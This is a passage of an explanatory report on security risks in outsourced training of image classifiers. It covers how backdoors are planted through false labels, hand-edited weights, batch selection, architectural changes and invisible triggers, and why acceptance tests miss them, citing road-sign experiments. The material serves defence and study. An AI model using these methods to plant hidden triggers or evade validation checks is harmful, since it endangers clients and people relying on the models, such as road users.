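# Security Risks of Outsourcing the Training of Image-Recognition Models

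## What a client hands over when it outsources training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training takes a lot of data and computing power, so companies often outsource part of it. They rent servers, order images and labels, hire a firm to run the training, or start from a network that someone else has trained. Each of these arrangements gives an outsider some influence over the finished model.

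An outsider can abuse that influence to plant a backdoor, which makes a model answer wrongly when a chosen trigger is present and normally otherwise. The trigger may be a mark, an object or a change to the whole image. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea for image classifiers. Its example was a traffic-sign model that classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a particular sticker on it, so the car may drive through the junction.

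The known backdoors come from research. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on a detection programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that hidden triggers have not yet appeared in real attacks. Tests of models from public repositories also found no sign of a coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. But a working backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, so the lack of sightings is weak evidence that none exist, and Reese and colleagues warn against taking comfort from it.

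### The network and its weights

A company (the client) might hire an outside party (the trainer) to train a classifier for traffic signs. The client first chooses a design for the network. For images, the usual choice has long been a convolutional neural network, a chain of layers of arithmetic that turns pixel values into a list of probabilities, one for each category. The category with the highest probability is the model's answer.

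The early layers of a convolutional network slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. A filter gives a high value wherever the pixels beneath it resemble its pattern, such as an edge or a patch of one colour. Later layers combine these values into larger shapes, and the last layers turn the shapes into scores for the categories. Layer *i* computes aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). It multiplies the previous layer's output aᵢ₋₁ by the numbers wᵢ, adds the constants bᵢ, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function φ. Vision transformers, a newer design, now compete with convolutional networks, but a client can order either in the same way.

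The client specifies the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and the function φ. Training determines the weights, which are the numbers inside the layers, often millions of them. The trainer runs labelled images through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the answers are from the labels, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. The goal is to find the weights with the smallest total loss over the training images.

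No practical method finds the optimal weights exactly, so trainers use approximate procedures such as stochastic gradient descent, which works through the images in small batches. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that even an honest trainer returns weights that may differ from the optimum. The client therefore has no correct set of weights to compare with the ones it receives.

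### The order and the acceptance test

The client next needs images of signs, which it may photograph itself or buy. Each image needs a label and usually a box marking where the sign is. The client withholds some of the labelled images as a validation set, which it uses to measure accuracy on pictures not used in training. Liu and colleagues used a US collection covering stop, speed-limit and warning signs, training on 6,889 images and keeping 1,724 for testing.

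*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical order, in which the client submits the training images, the training procedure, the architecture and the settings. The settings include the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many images go into a step). The client receives a file of weights in return.

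The client then runs the acceptance test. Gu and colleagues formalised the rule. If Θ′ stands for the returned weights and a* for the agreed target, the client accepts when

accuracy(Θ′, validation set) ≥ a*

The accuracy target can come from the client's experience in the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or a service-level agreement with the trainer. The trainer never receives the validation images, so it cannot fit the model to them. Testing the model on these images is a sensible way to catch a trainer who has cut corners or made mistakes, but it measures accuracy only on ordinary images, so a backdoored model can pass.

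A client with a smaller budget can skip most of the training by using transfer learning. The client takes a network that someone else has trained for a related task and retrains part of it, often only the last few layers. The early filters for edges and shapes are useful for almost any picture, so a few hours on one graphics processor can replace weeks on many. The client downloads the weights from an online repository and checks their accuracy, either on the public validation images that usually accompany them or on its own images. It then adapts the network to its own signs and runs the same kind of acceptance test on the adapted model.

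### What the attacker wants

A malicious trainer has two aims. The returned model must reach the client's required accuracy, a*, on validation images the trainer has never seen, or the client will reject it. It must also answer wrongly whenever the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues represent the trigger as a function P, with P(x) = 1 if image x contains it and 0 if not. For every image with P(x) = 1, the returned model's answer must differ from an honestly trained model's. Mistakes that an honestly trained model would also make therefore do not count as a backdoor.

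An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for every marked stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong answer is enough.

Researchers report two figures, one for each aim. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. For untargeted attacks, where no single answer counts as success, Liu and colleagues calculate this rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean ones.

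The client's choice of architecture limits the attacker. The client would immediately notice an extra layer or a second network that detects the trigger, so the attacker has to put the backdoor in the weights of the network the client specified. Within that limit, Gu and colleagues assume the trainer can do anything, including adding images with false labels, changing the learning rate or batch size, and setting weights by hand. In transfer learning, both of the attacker's aims apply to the adapted model, although the attacker takes no part in the retraining.

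### Who can change what

The trainer is only one of the outsiders involved when a client outsources training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists what an attacker may control during training: part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, or the code of the learning algorithm. In an order for a traffic-sign model, six kinds of supplier control these things.

| Party | What it can change | What the client can still see |
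|---|---|---|
| Data seller | Images and labels, before delivery | Every delivered image and label, but not how the seller produced them |
| Labeller | The labels and boxes on the client's images | Its own images and the returned labels, which it can spot-check |
| Cloud operator | The machines, and the software beneath the client's own code | Its code, logs and intermediate weights, as the rented machine reports them |
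| Contracted trainer | Images, labels, code, settings and the weights themselves | The architecture it ordered and the returned weights |
| Model repository, or whoever uploads to it | The weights and files on offer | The downloaded files and the published accuracy figures |
| Library maintainer | Code that loads images, computes training steps or saves the model | The source code, where it is open |

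An intruder on the supplier's systems, or one of the supplier's employees, gains the same powers as a malicious supplier. The attacker in the repository row does not have to train a model from scratch. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes attackers who take an existing model and continue its training on poisoned data. Poisoning means adding or altering training images or labels to change what the model learns.

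One firm may also fill several of these roles, which can weaken the acceptance test. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes throughout that the defender has a clean set of images not used in training. A client that bought its training and validation images from the same seller, with labels from the same contractor, cannot be sure it has such a set.

### Renting servers and buying a service

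"Training in the cloud" can refer to two different kinds of service. Gu and colleagues report that in 2017 Google offered a service that trained a model for customers who uploaded a model description and training data. Amazon offered a virtual machine with common deep-learning software already installed, on which customers ran the training themselves.

A client that rents bare servers keeps control of the training code. Its engineers start the run, watch the loss and can copy the weights at any point. To plant a backdoor, the server operator would have to tamper with the client's job, for instance by altering files or memory while it runs. A client that buys the complete service cannot observe the training, so the trainer can run a different job and send back the result. Bare servers are not necessarily safer, though, because much depends on who owns them. Liu and colleagues mention a start-up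 whose customers rented out their own graphics processors for other people's training.

Many arrangements fall between these two. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from New Zealand's NCSC, covers everything from in-house development to a fully outsourced system for which the buyer provides only the training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first issued the guidance, and agencies of seven other countries, including New Zealand, co-signed it.

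### How vehicle developers buy these inputs

Recent announcements show vehicle developers making most of these purchases. For computing power, the British driving-software company Wayve relies on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Microsoft that Wayve was not building its own cloud infrastructure. The server-rental company CoreWeave names Wayve and the carmaker Nissan as customers in *Wayve, Decart, NEURA Robotics, Nissan*. Aumovio, a parts supplier that split off from Continental, has made Amazon's AWS its preferred cloud provider for autonomous-vehicle work, according to TechFinitive's *Nvidia, Amazon drive autonomous vehicle ambitions with AI products for self-driving cars*. Much of this evidence comes from the sellers. It shows that developers rent computing power, but not whether they or the provider run the training code.

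Outside companies also handle driving data. Uber and the chip maker NVIDIA are building a "data factory" to select recordings of rare situations from vehicle fleets, according to NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on backdoor attacks, lists crowdsourced labeling as a common source of untrusted training data, along with scraped images and third-party uploads. That claim is about machine learning in general, not carmakers specifically.

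Trained models are also available. NVIDIA offers vehicle developers open driving models with a simulator and datasets. Wayve licenses its driving model directly to carmakers. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that Wayve also supplies tools to customise the model for particular vehicles and brands, and that the first passenger cars are due in 2027. Although these models do far more than classify signs, a carmaker that customises one is in much the same position as the transfer-learning client. It is also one step further from the training than Wayve, which itself rents the servers used for training.

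### Control of the data and control of the training

How well a client can defend itself depends on which of two kinds of attacker it faces. A data-level attacker can change the training data but not the training procedure. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a strict version of this attacker, who may alter a dataset at will before releasing it but knows nothing about the architecture or loss function of whoever downloads it. Because the client still runs the training, it can search the images for anomalies, drop suspicious ones, or choose a procedure that limits the effect of a few bad examples.

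A training-level attacker controls the training procedure and can return any weights. Filtering the images beforehand does not help, because the client does not know which images the trainer used. Jia and colleagues note that such a trainer can use as much poisoned data as it likes, since it never has to show any of it. A robust training procedure offers no protection either if the trainer does not follow it. Even a promise to leave every image and label untouched would not rule out a backdoor, because researchers have planted backdoors by changing only the order of the training images.

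An attacker who controls training can do more than one who can only tamper with the data, but may not use that extra power. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) considers a client that has clean data but lacks computing power, so it outsources the training. The trainer adds poisoned images but otherwise follows the standard procedure, even though it could change that procedure.

Liu and colleagues argue that studies of attacks should assume a weak attacker, to show that even limited access is dangerous, while studies of defences should assume a strong one. But according to Jia and colleagues, much of the work on defences covers only attackers who can change the dataset. A defence that works against those attackers may give no protection to a client that has bought training as a service.

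### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Stickers on road signs also appear in separate research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an honestly trained model misclassifies them. NIST cites an experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and caused a classifier that nobody had tampered with to misclassify them. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for a pattern that exploits one of its weaknesses, either by studying the weights or by sending the model many test images.

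In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger before the model is trained to respond to it, and so can pick something that draws no attention, such as the yellow Post-it note in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, since someone has to influence the training and later put the trigger in front of the camera.

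Defences against adversarial examples will not necessarily stop backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to survive any such defence, because classifiers normally work by picking out a property of an image and treating images that have it differently.

In a finished model, a planted backdoor can be hard to distinguish from a weakness learned in honest training. Reese and colleagues found that honest training can leave "natural trojans", which are shortcuts a network learns from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger. An inspector who finds a pattern that reliably changes a model's answer has therefore found a weakness, but has not yet shown that anybody put it there.

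## How a malicious trainer hides a trigger in an image classifier

The simplest backdoored classifier would process the image and the trigger separately. Gu and colleagues sketch a version in which one network classifies the image, another detects the trigger, and a final layer substitutes the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. But the client fixes the architecture, so the attacker instead needs weights that make the client's network behave like all three parts combined. Ordinary training can find such weights if the trainer adds suitable examples to the training data.

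### Teaching a second rule with false labels

The trainer copies some of the training images, puts the trigger on each copy and gives it the label the attacker wants. A marked stop sign, for example, gets the label "speed limit". The trainer then mixes the copies with the honest images and trains the network in the usual way. The training procedure cannot tell true labels from false ones. It simply reduces the sum of two quantities:

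total loss = loss on the honest images + loss on the triggered copies, measured against their false labels

A network that has learned only to recognise signs does badly on the triggered copies, because it labels every marked stop sign "stop" when the training label is "speed limit". If it labelled all stop signs "speed limit", it would get the unmarked ones wrong. Each copy differs from its original only in the trigger, so the network has to use the trigger to do well on both. It could in principle memorise every copy separately, but the same mark appears on all of them and is much easier to learn. Once the network responds to the mark itself, it also labels marked stop signs outside the training set "speed limit".

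The network needs spare capacity for this second rule. The universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but not whether a particular network has room to spare. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by switching off the filters of a convolutional network one at a time. For about 90% of the filters, accuracy fell by less than 5%. Few filters were essential on their own, though removing all of that 90% at once might do more damage. Hong and colleagues also point out that some neurons in honestly trained models respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns that have little effect on the final answer, and an attacker can use those neurons.

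### The digit experiments

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network they trained without a backdoor had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. It classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. The trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

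The single-pixel trigger experiments covered all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The attacked networks' error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and in some cases 0.05 points lower. On triggered images, an error means that the network did not give the attacker's label, so a low error rate means that the attack worked. The highest rate was 0.09%, for 1s with the trigger that the network was supposed to read as 5s.

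In a more demanding attack, the model had to classify every digit carrying the trigger as the next digit up, so it had to learn a second label for each digit. Its average error was 0.48% on ordinary images, compared with 0.50% for the honestly trained network. On triggered images, where the attacker's label counted as correct, its average error was 0.56%.

The attack worked even when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on ordinary images. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before the network would learn both to classify ordinary images correctly and to respond to the trigger. An attacker who controlled only the training data could not have made that change.

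### Road signs and the Post-it note

Digits in a fixed position on a plain background are an easy case. Gu and colleagues next used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network called Faster R-CNN, at the time a leading design for finding objects in pictures. One part of the network extracts features from the whole picture, another proposes boxes that might contain a sign, and the last decides whether each box holds a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign.

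Gu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each model was trained to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when its trigger was present. The triggers were about the size of a Post-it note and were placed near the bottom of the sign. The researchers pasted them onto the training images digitally, scaling each trigger to the size of the sign but not matching the sign's angle.

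| Model | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A client with an accuracy target of 87% would have accepted all three backdoored models, and the model with the flower trigger scored slightly higher than the honestly trained one. Accuracy changed more on ordinary speed-limit signs, where it fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. A client that checked each category separately might have become suspicious of the model with the bomb trigger. But with only one model for each trigger, the effect of the backdoor cannot be distinguished from normal variation between training runs.

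Gu and colleagues also trained an untargeted version, in which the yellow square made the model output a random wrong category. Its accuracy was 86.4% on unmarked signs and 1.3% on marked ones. A network trained without the backdoor scored 82.0% on marked signs, eight points lower than on unmarked ones. The square therefore reduces accuracy a little by itself, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, but the backdoor causes nearly all of the errors.

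BadNets reports a test outside the dataset, using a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, even though it had been trained on digitally pasted squares. One photograph does not show how often this would work at other distances, at other angles or in other light.

### Where the backdoor sits in the network

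In the digit models, Gu and colleagues could see the backdoor directly, because some filters in the first layer had learned to detect the bright pixels. They found no such filters in the road-sign models, probably because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. Those models may instead have built up their trigger detector over several layers, as they do for other shapes.

Gu and colleagues found the trigger detector in the last convolutional layer by averaging each neuron's output over clean images and again over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, while the others behaved the same with or without it. This helps explain why the model stays accurate on clean images, where the trigger neurons are inactive and so have almost no influence on the classification.

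### Survival through transfer learning

The position of these neurons also matters to a client that downloads a model and adapts it. Gu and colleagues imagined a client that uses the backdoored US network to build a classifier for Swedish signs. This client follows the common practice of keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the fully connected layers from scratch, here on clean Swedish images, which does not change the trigger neurons.

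| Swedish network built from | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Strengthened backdoored network | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoored network was more accurate than the honestly trained one on clean Swedish signs. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell by 13.3 points, while the honestly trained network lost only 2.5. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons still fired for the trigger. However, the new layers had not been trained on triggered images, so they had not learned to connect those neurons with a particular answer. The backdoor still caused mistakes, but the attacker could no longer use it to make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit.

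The abstract of the BadNets paper reports a larger drop of 25 points, from a strengthened version of the attack. Before releasing the US network, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons by a constant to make them fire more strongly. With a factor of 20, accuracy on images with the trigger was 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2%. Accuracy on clean images was also 4.4 points below the honest network's, so a user with a strict acceptance test might have rejected the model. Larger factors reduced both accuracies further.

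A backdoor is less likely to survive if the client retrains more of the network. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took backdoored classifiers for German traffic signs and retrained them on a much smaller set of 3,158 Belgian signs. Backdoors planted with false labels faded slowly as training continued, probably because the retraining kept adjusting the model's weights instead of freezing the convolutional layers. A client that retrains only the last layers to save money gets much less of this protection.

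### Editing the weights by hand

All the backdoors described so far came from training on triggered images. A trainer who controls the whole process can also change a finished model's weights directly. Hong and colleagues started with honestly trained networks and looked for neurons that the model could do without. They altered the weights so that these neurons responded strongly to the trigger, then connected them to the score for the attacker's chosen category.

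In tests on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects and faces of public figures, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in every case, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most about three percentage points. The method required 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the original training data. Editing took a few minutes for simple networks and about an hour for the face-recognition network.

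Someone could therefore download a clean model, edit it and upload the altered copy without doing any training. This attack would leave no poisoned images to find, and any record of the original training would be genuine. Hong and colleagues compare the client's position to that of a company that orders software and receives only the compiled program. They doubt that any automatic tool could find every backdoor in a model or a compiled program.

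The evidence is mixed on whether retraining removes a hand-edited backdoor, so a client cannot count on it. Hong and colleagues retrained their edited models for five epochs (full passes through the data) on the same task, and the attack success rate fell by only about 11%. In the Belgian experiment, a single epoch removed the hand-edited backdoor completely, but that client was retraining for a new set of signs, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues had a weaker backdoor to begin with. In their test on small photographs, hand edits cut accuracy on triggered images to 19.6%, whereas false labels cut it to 10.1%, close to random guessing.

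### Planting a backdoor with honest images

False labels are also unnecessary if the attacker can choose which honest images the network sees at each step. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights according to the average effect of a small batch of images. Very different batches can have nearly the same average effect. An attacker can therefore look for a batch of untouched, correctly labelled images for which

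weight change from the honest batch ≈ weight change from a batch of triggered images with false labels

The network then moves towards the backdoor even though it never sees the trigger during training.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) tested such attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With a flag-like trigger covering the whole image, the attack success rate was 91% when the attacker could see the model's weights, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target categories. It was 68% when the attacker had to use a substitute model, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Ordinary poisoning with false labels succeeded over 99% of the time. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed close to that of normal training.

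A smaller trigger, nine white lines across the top of the image, did much worse. It succeeded at best 34% of the time with access to the model and 18% without, compared with about 10% by chance. The method is therefore far less reliable for triggers that cover only part of the image, and a sticker on a road sign covers even less of the image than these lines do.

Shumailov and colleagues describe their attacks as changes to the order of the data, but in their backdoor attack the attacker also selects the contents of each batch, so some images can appear repeatedly and others not at all. When they changed only the order of whole batches, the main effect was damage to the model. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 91% to between 78% and 80%, a drop that an acceptance test could well reveal.

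A trainer with complete control has easier options than this method. It matters more for an attacker who controls only the software that feeds images into training, or for a trainer who expects the client to check every image and label, since that check would find nothing wrong.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Retraining every weight from scratch removes a backdoor that exists only in the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore put one in the architecture. They replaced a standard layer near the end of the network with a modified version that also received the original picture. The layer's fixed arithmetic produced a value near zero for ordinary pictures and a very large value for pictures containing a small black-and-white checkerboard. The large value swamped the signals from the rest of the network.

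The detector in the modified layer had no trainable weights, so retraining could not adjust it. If the detector fired often during training, the rest of the network might still learn to cancel it out. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that hardly ever occurs in ordinary images.

On CIFAR-10, the best of 50 networks with this layer scored 80.2% on clean images and 10.0% on triggered ones, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture again on photographs of 12 celebrities. The checkerboard trigger still reduced accuracy to chance, and in one example the network identified every marked face as Will Smith. Backdoors planted by false labels or hand editing had no effect after the same retraining.

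This kind of backdoor has two weaknesses. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the design treats all categories alike and the attacker does not know what weights later training will produce. The backdoor also needs an unusual direct route from the input picture to a late layer, and a client can reject any architecture that has one. Such a route is harder to spot in networks designed by automated search, because their connections are often irregular. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to make such a search produce backdoors on its own, but the resulting backdoors were too weak to change many answers and disappeared after a few epochs of further training.

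It remains unclear how well inspection works in general. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) found no mainstream benchmark with detailed labels for malicious structures. Without one, researchers cannot easily measure how many hidden structures a defence finds or how completely it repairs them.

### Triggers that people cannot see

A yellow square on a stop sign is easy to see once someone knows to look for it. Later attacks use changes to the picture that people are unlikely to notice. Jia and colleagues describe several that a malicious trainer could use:

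- WaNet stretches and bends the whole image very slightly.
- BppAttack reduces the number of colours and adds noise to make the change less obvious. The exact change depends on the image, so the trainer also has to teach the network to tell it apart from other small disturbances.
- Adaptive Blend hides part of the trigger at random in each training image and leaves the correct label on some of the triggered images. This makes the backdoor harder to find in the network's internal values as well as in the pictures.
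- The Wasserstein attack uses a second neural network to generate a trigger for each image. The attacker trains that network to keep the internal values for triggered images close to those for ordinary ones.

Some of these attacks require control of the training itself. BppAttack requires changes to both the training procedure and the data, and the Wasserstein attack needs access to the model during training. Jia and colleagues report that the Wasserstein attack can succeed almost every time without reducing accuracy on clean images, and they knew of no earlier defence against it.

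If the trainer never shows the client the training images, making the trigger invisible helps only after deployment, when someone looks at the pictures that caused the model to fail. The attacker also has to get the trigger into those pictures. Anyone with access to a sign can put a sticker on it, but a slight distortion of the entire image is much harder to produce from the roadside and would probably require access to the camera or to the software that handles its pictures.

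### Current vision models

The sign, digit and photograph experiments above all used networks from before vision transformers became common, and many used images only 28 or 32 pixels across. But teaching a second rule with false labels requires only a model that learns from labelled examples and has enough capacity for both rules, whether or not it uses convolutional filters. Vision transformers meet those conditions, so there is good reason to expect the same weakness in them, although the success rates from 2017 may not carry over.

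A larger model may also make a backdoor easier to hide. In the 2026 report on IARPA's detection programme, Reese and colleagues found that statistical tests on a model's weights worked best on smaller models. In large, complex ones, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to pick out. This is consistent with the idea that only a small part of the network is needed to recognise the trigger, and that this part becomes an even smaller share of the total as weights are added for the main task.

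### What remains when the client fixes the architecture and the data

A client can specify both the architecture and the training images in its order. It can enforce the architecture by loading the returned weights into its own copy of the network, which leaves out any layer or connection the trainer added. This protects the client only if it knows where that copy came from. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that developers often copy network definitions from open-source projects, and that even standard designs circulate in several slightly different versions.

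Specifying the images gives much weaker protection, because the client cannot tell from the weights whether the trainer used them. The table shows what a malicious trainer could still do if the client could ensure that only the agreed images and labels were used.

| Way of planting the backdoor | Client enforces the architecture | Client enforces the architecture and the images |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered copies with false labels | Possible | Ruled out |
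| Hand-edited weights | Possible | Possible |
| Selected batches of honest images | Possible | Possible, unless the client also controls how the images enter each batch |
| Extra structure in the architecture | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Invisible triggers have no separate row in the table because they are a choice of mark, and the attacker still needs a way to teach the network to respond to it. The four attacks Jia and colleagues describe all add triggered images to the training data, so enforcing which images are used for training would stop them as described.

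To prevent a trainer from selecting batches, Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their training came from. The client could, for example, fix the random numbers that decide the order of the images and check that every image appears once in each epoch. Even this would not stop a trainer from completing the agreed training and then editing the weights before returning them. To rule that out, the client has to verify that the weights it received are the ones the agreed training produced.

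## Why testing the finished model can miss the trigger

A client that cannot check how the trainer produced the weights can still run the finished model on as many images as it likes. Whether this exposes a backdoor depends on how often the trigger appears in those images. If a share p of all images contain the trigger and the client draws n test images at random, the chance of drawing at least one triggered image is

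1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a validation set of 1,700 images, about the number that Liu and colleagues kept back from their road-sign collection.

| Images that contain the trigger | Chance that 1,700 tests include one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | About 30 million |

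An attacker has good reason to choose a mark that hardly ever occurs by itself, since accidental activations could reveal the backdoor. If only the attacker ever puts the mark on a sign, then p, the chance that a test image contains it, is practically zero until the attack begins. Even with twice as many tests, the chance of finding the trigger would still be negligible.

Even if the client's test set happens to include an image with the trigger, the client may not notice it. A model with 90% accuracy makes about 170 mistakes on 1,700 images. One misread stop sign lowers the accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, and the client would have to check the mistakes one by one to see what was odd about that image.

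The client could also test the model on signs it has marked itself, but blind guessing is unlikely to find an unusual trigger. The guess need not be exact, since a real Post-it note set off a model trained on digital squares. Even so, a black-and-white patch of ten by ten pixels allows about 10³⁰ patterns, and a trigger could also use colour, appear in different positions or change the whole image.

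*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) proves a general limit on random testing. In its setting, a client must choose the more accurate of two models with help from two outside parties, only one of whom is honest. If the client learns the correct answers only for randomly drawn examples, it needs at least 1/η of them to guarantee choosing a model whose error rate is within η of the better one's. A backdoor that affects one image in 10 million changes the error rate by at most one in 10 million, so the client would need at least 10 million labelled images to be sure of detecting the difference.

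The client can do much better if it knows how often each input occurs and can request the correct answer for any input it chooses. The outside parties then help it draw examples on which the two models disagree, and the client has to look up only one correct answer itself. However, the honest party may need an impractical amount of computing to help. Two separately trained models would also disagree on many ordinary images, and few of the images they disagree on would contain the trigger.

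### How much a small drop in accuracy means

A backdoor can also show up indirectly, as slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images. The client has to distinguish such a drop from chance variation in its test. For a model with true accuracy a, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n random images is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 90% accuracy and 1,700 images, this is about 0.7 percentage points.

In the road-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the model with the yellow-square trigger scored 0.7 points below the honestly trained one. A client who tested the same model on two different samples of 1,700 images could easily see a difference that large. The client would need about 7,300 images for a 0.7-point drop to equal two standard errors, and more to detect the drop reliably.

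Honest training runs produce models with different accuracy because they start from different random weights and use the training images in a different order. Testing on more images does not remove this variation, so even a client that measured a model's accuracy perfectly would not know whether a small shortfall came from a backdoor or an unlucky run.

### Testing each category separately

Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when accuracy in one category falls sharply. The model with the bomb trigger was 2.9 points less accurate than the honest network overall, but 12 points less accurate on unmarked speed-limit signs. Judging by the published averages, speed-limit signs made up a little under a quarter of the test images, which limited their effect on the overall figure. Accuracy on warning signs, the largest category, rose slightly and offset part of the drop.

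With the same mix of signs, a validation set of 1,700 images would contain about 380 speed-limit signs, giving a standard error of about 1.6 points for that category. The bomb model's drop is more than seven times the standard error and would be hard to attribute to the choice of test images. The yellow-square model's drop of 5.4 points would also stand out, while the flower model's 3.6 points would be borderline. Testing by category is worth doing because it takes almost no extra work once the client has labelled images.

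Some backdoors barely change a model's error rate on unmarked images. In one digit-recognition model trained to read every marked digit as the next one up, that rate rose by at most 0.2 percentage points for any digit and fell for four of the ten.

Testing by category also becomes less precise as the number of categories grows. For a classifier of 40 types of sign, a test set of 1,700 images would contain about 42 of each type, giving a standard error of 4.6 points. Among 40 comparisons, about two would differ by more than two standard errors by chance alone. A careful trainer can also run the same test before delivery and keep training until no category looks suspicious.

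### What the client gives up by outsourcing

All these comparisons use an honestly trained network that Gu and colleagues made for the purpose. A client that outsources its training usually has no such reference. It may have a simpler model of its own, but that model is a poor guide to how accurately the full network should recognise speed-limit signs. The client could get a proper reference by training the full network in-house, but then it would have no reason to outsource. Jia and colleagues instead get a reference by ordering the same training from several providers and comparing the results.

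A client that buys a complete service must also rely on the trainer's own records of the training. The trainer could invent those records or take them from an honest run that produced a different model.

The client also no longer knows exactly what data the model was trained on. If a test driver reports that the model misread a stop sign with a yellow square on it, an in-house team could search its training images for yellow squares and check their labels. A client that outsourced the training can search only the images it sent, and the trainer may have added others.

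### Validation images from a poisoned source

So far this section has assumed that the validation images are labelled correctly. If a data seller or labeller poisons the collection before the client divides it into training and validation images, some triggered images will end up in the validation set with the attacker's labels. The test then counts the attacker's label as the correct answer for those images.

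Suppose 34 of the 1,700 validation images show marked stop signs mislabeled "speed limit". A clean model that classifies 90% of the other images correctly and all 34 marked signs as stop signs scores 88.2%, because those 34 answers count as errors. A backdoored model that is equally accurate on the other images but labels 90% of the marked signs "speed limit" scores 90%. The client would prefer the backdoored model and, with a target of 89%, would reject the clean one.

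A client that downloads a model can have the same problem if it relies on the validation images supplied with the model, because an attacker who uploads a model could include images on which it performs well.

The client can avoid this by photographing and labelling some signs itself. It can also examine the supplied images that its own model, or a person, labels differently from the supplier. The trigger is no longer rare in a poisoned validation set, so these disagreements might reveal it. A clean validation set has no false labels, but it also lacks the triggered images, so the client again faces the problem of a very small p.

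### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

More images, a reference model or cleaner data would help against many backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a trainer could plant a backdoor that no feasible test would find. They used methods from cryptography, where a security proof shows that breaking a system would require solving a problem researchers believe is too hard for any computer.

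They consider a classifier with two possible answers, −1 and +1. Their attacker uses two algorithms. *Backdoor* takes the place of honest training and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. *Activate* takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly changed input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifiers that *Backdoor* produces from those that honest training produces. More precisely, let A be any algorithm that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The difference

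| Pr[A outputs 1 for a backdoored model] − Pr[A outputs 1 for an honest model] |

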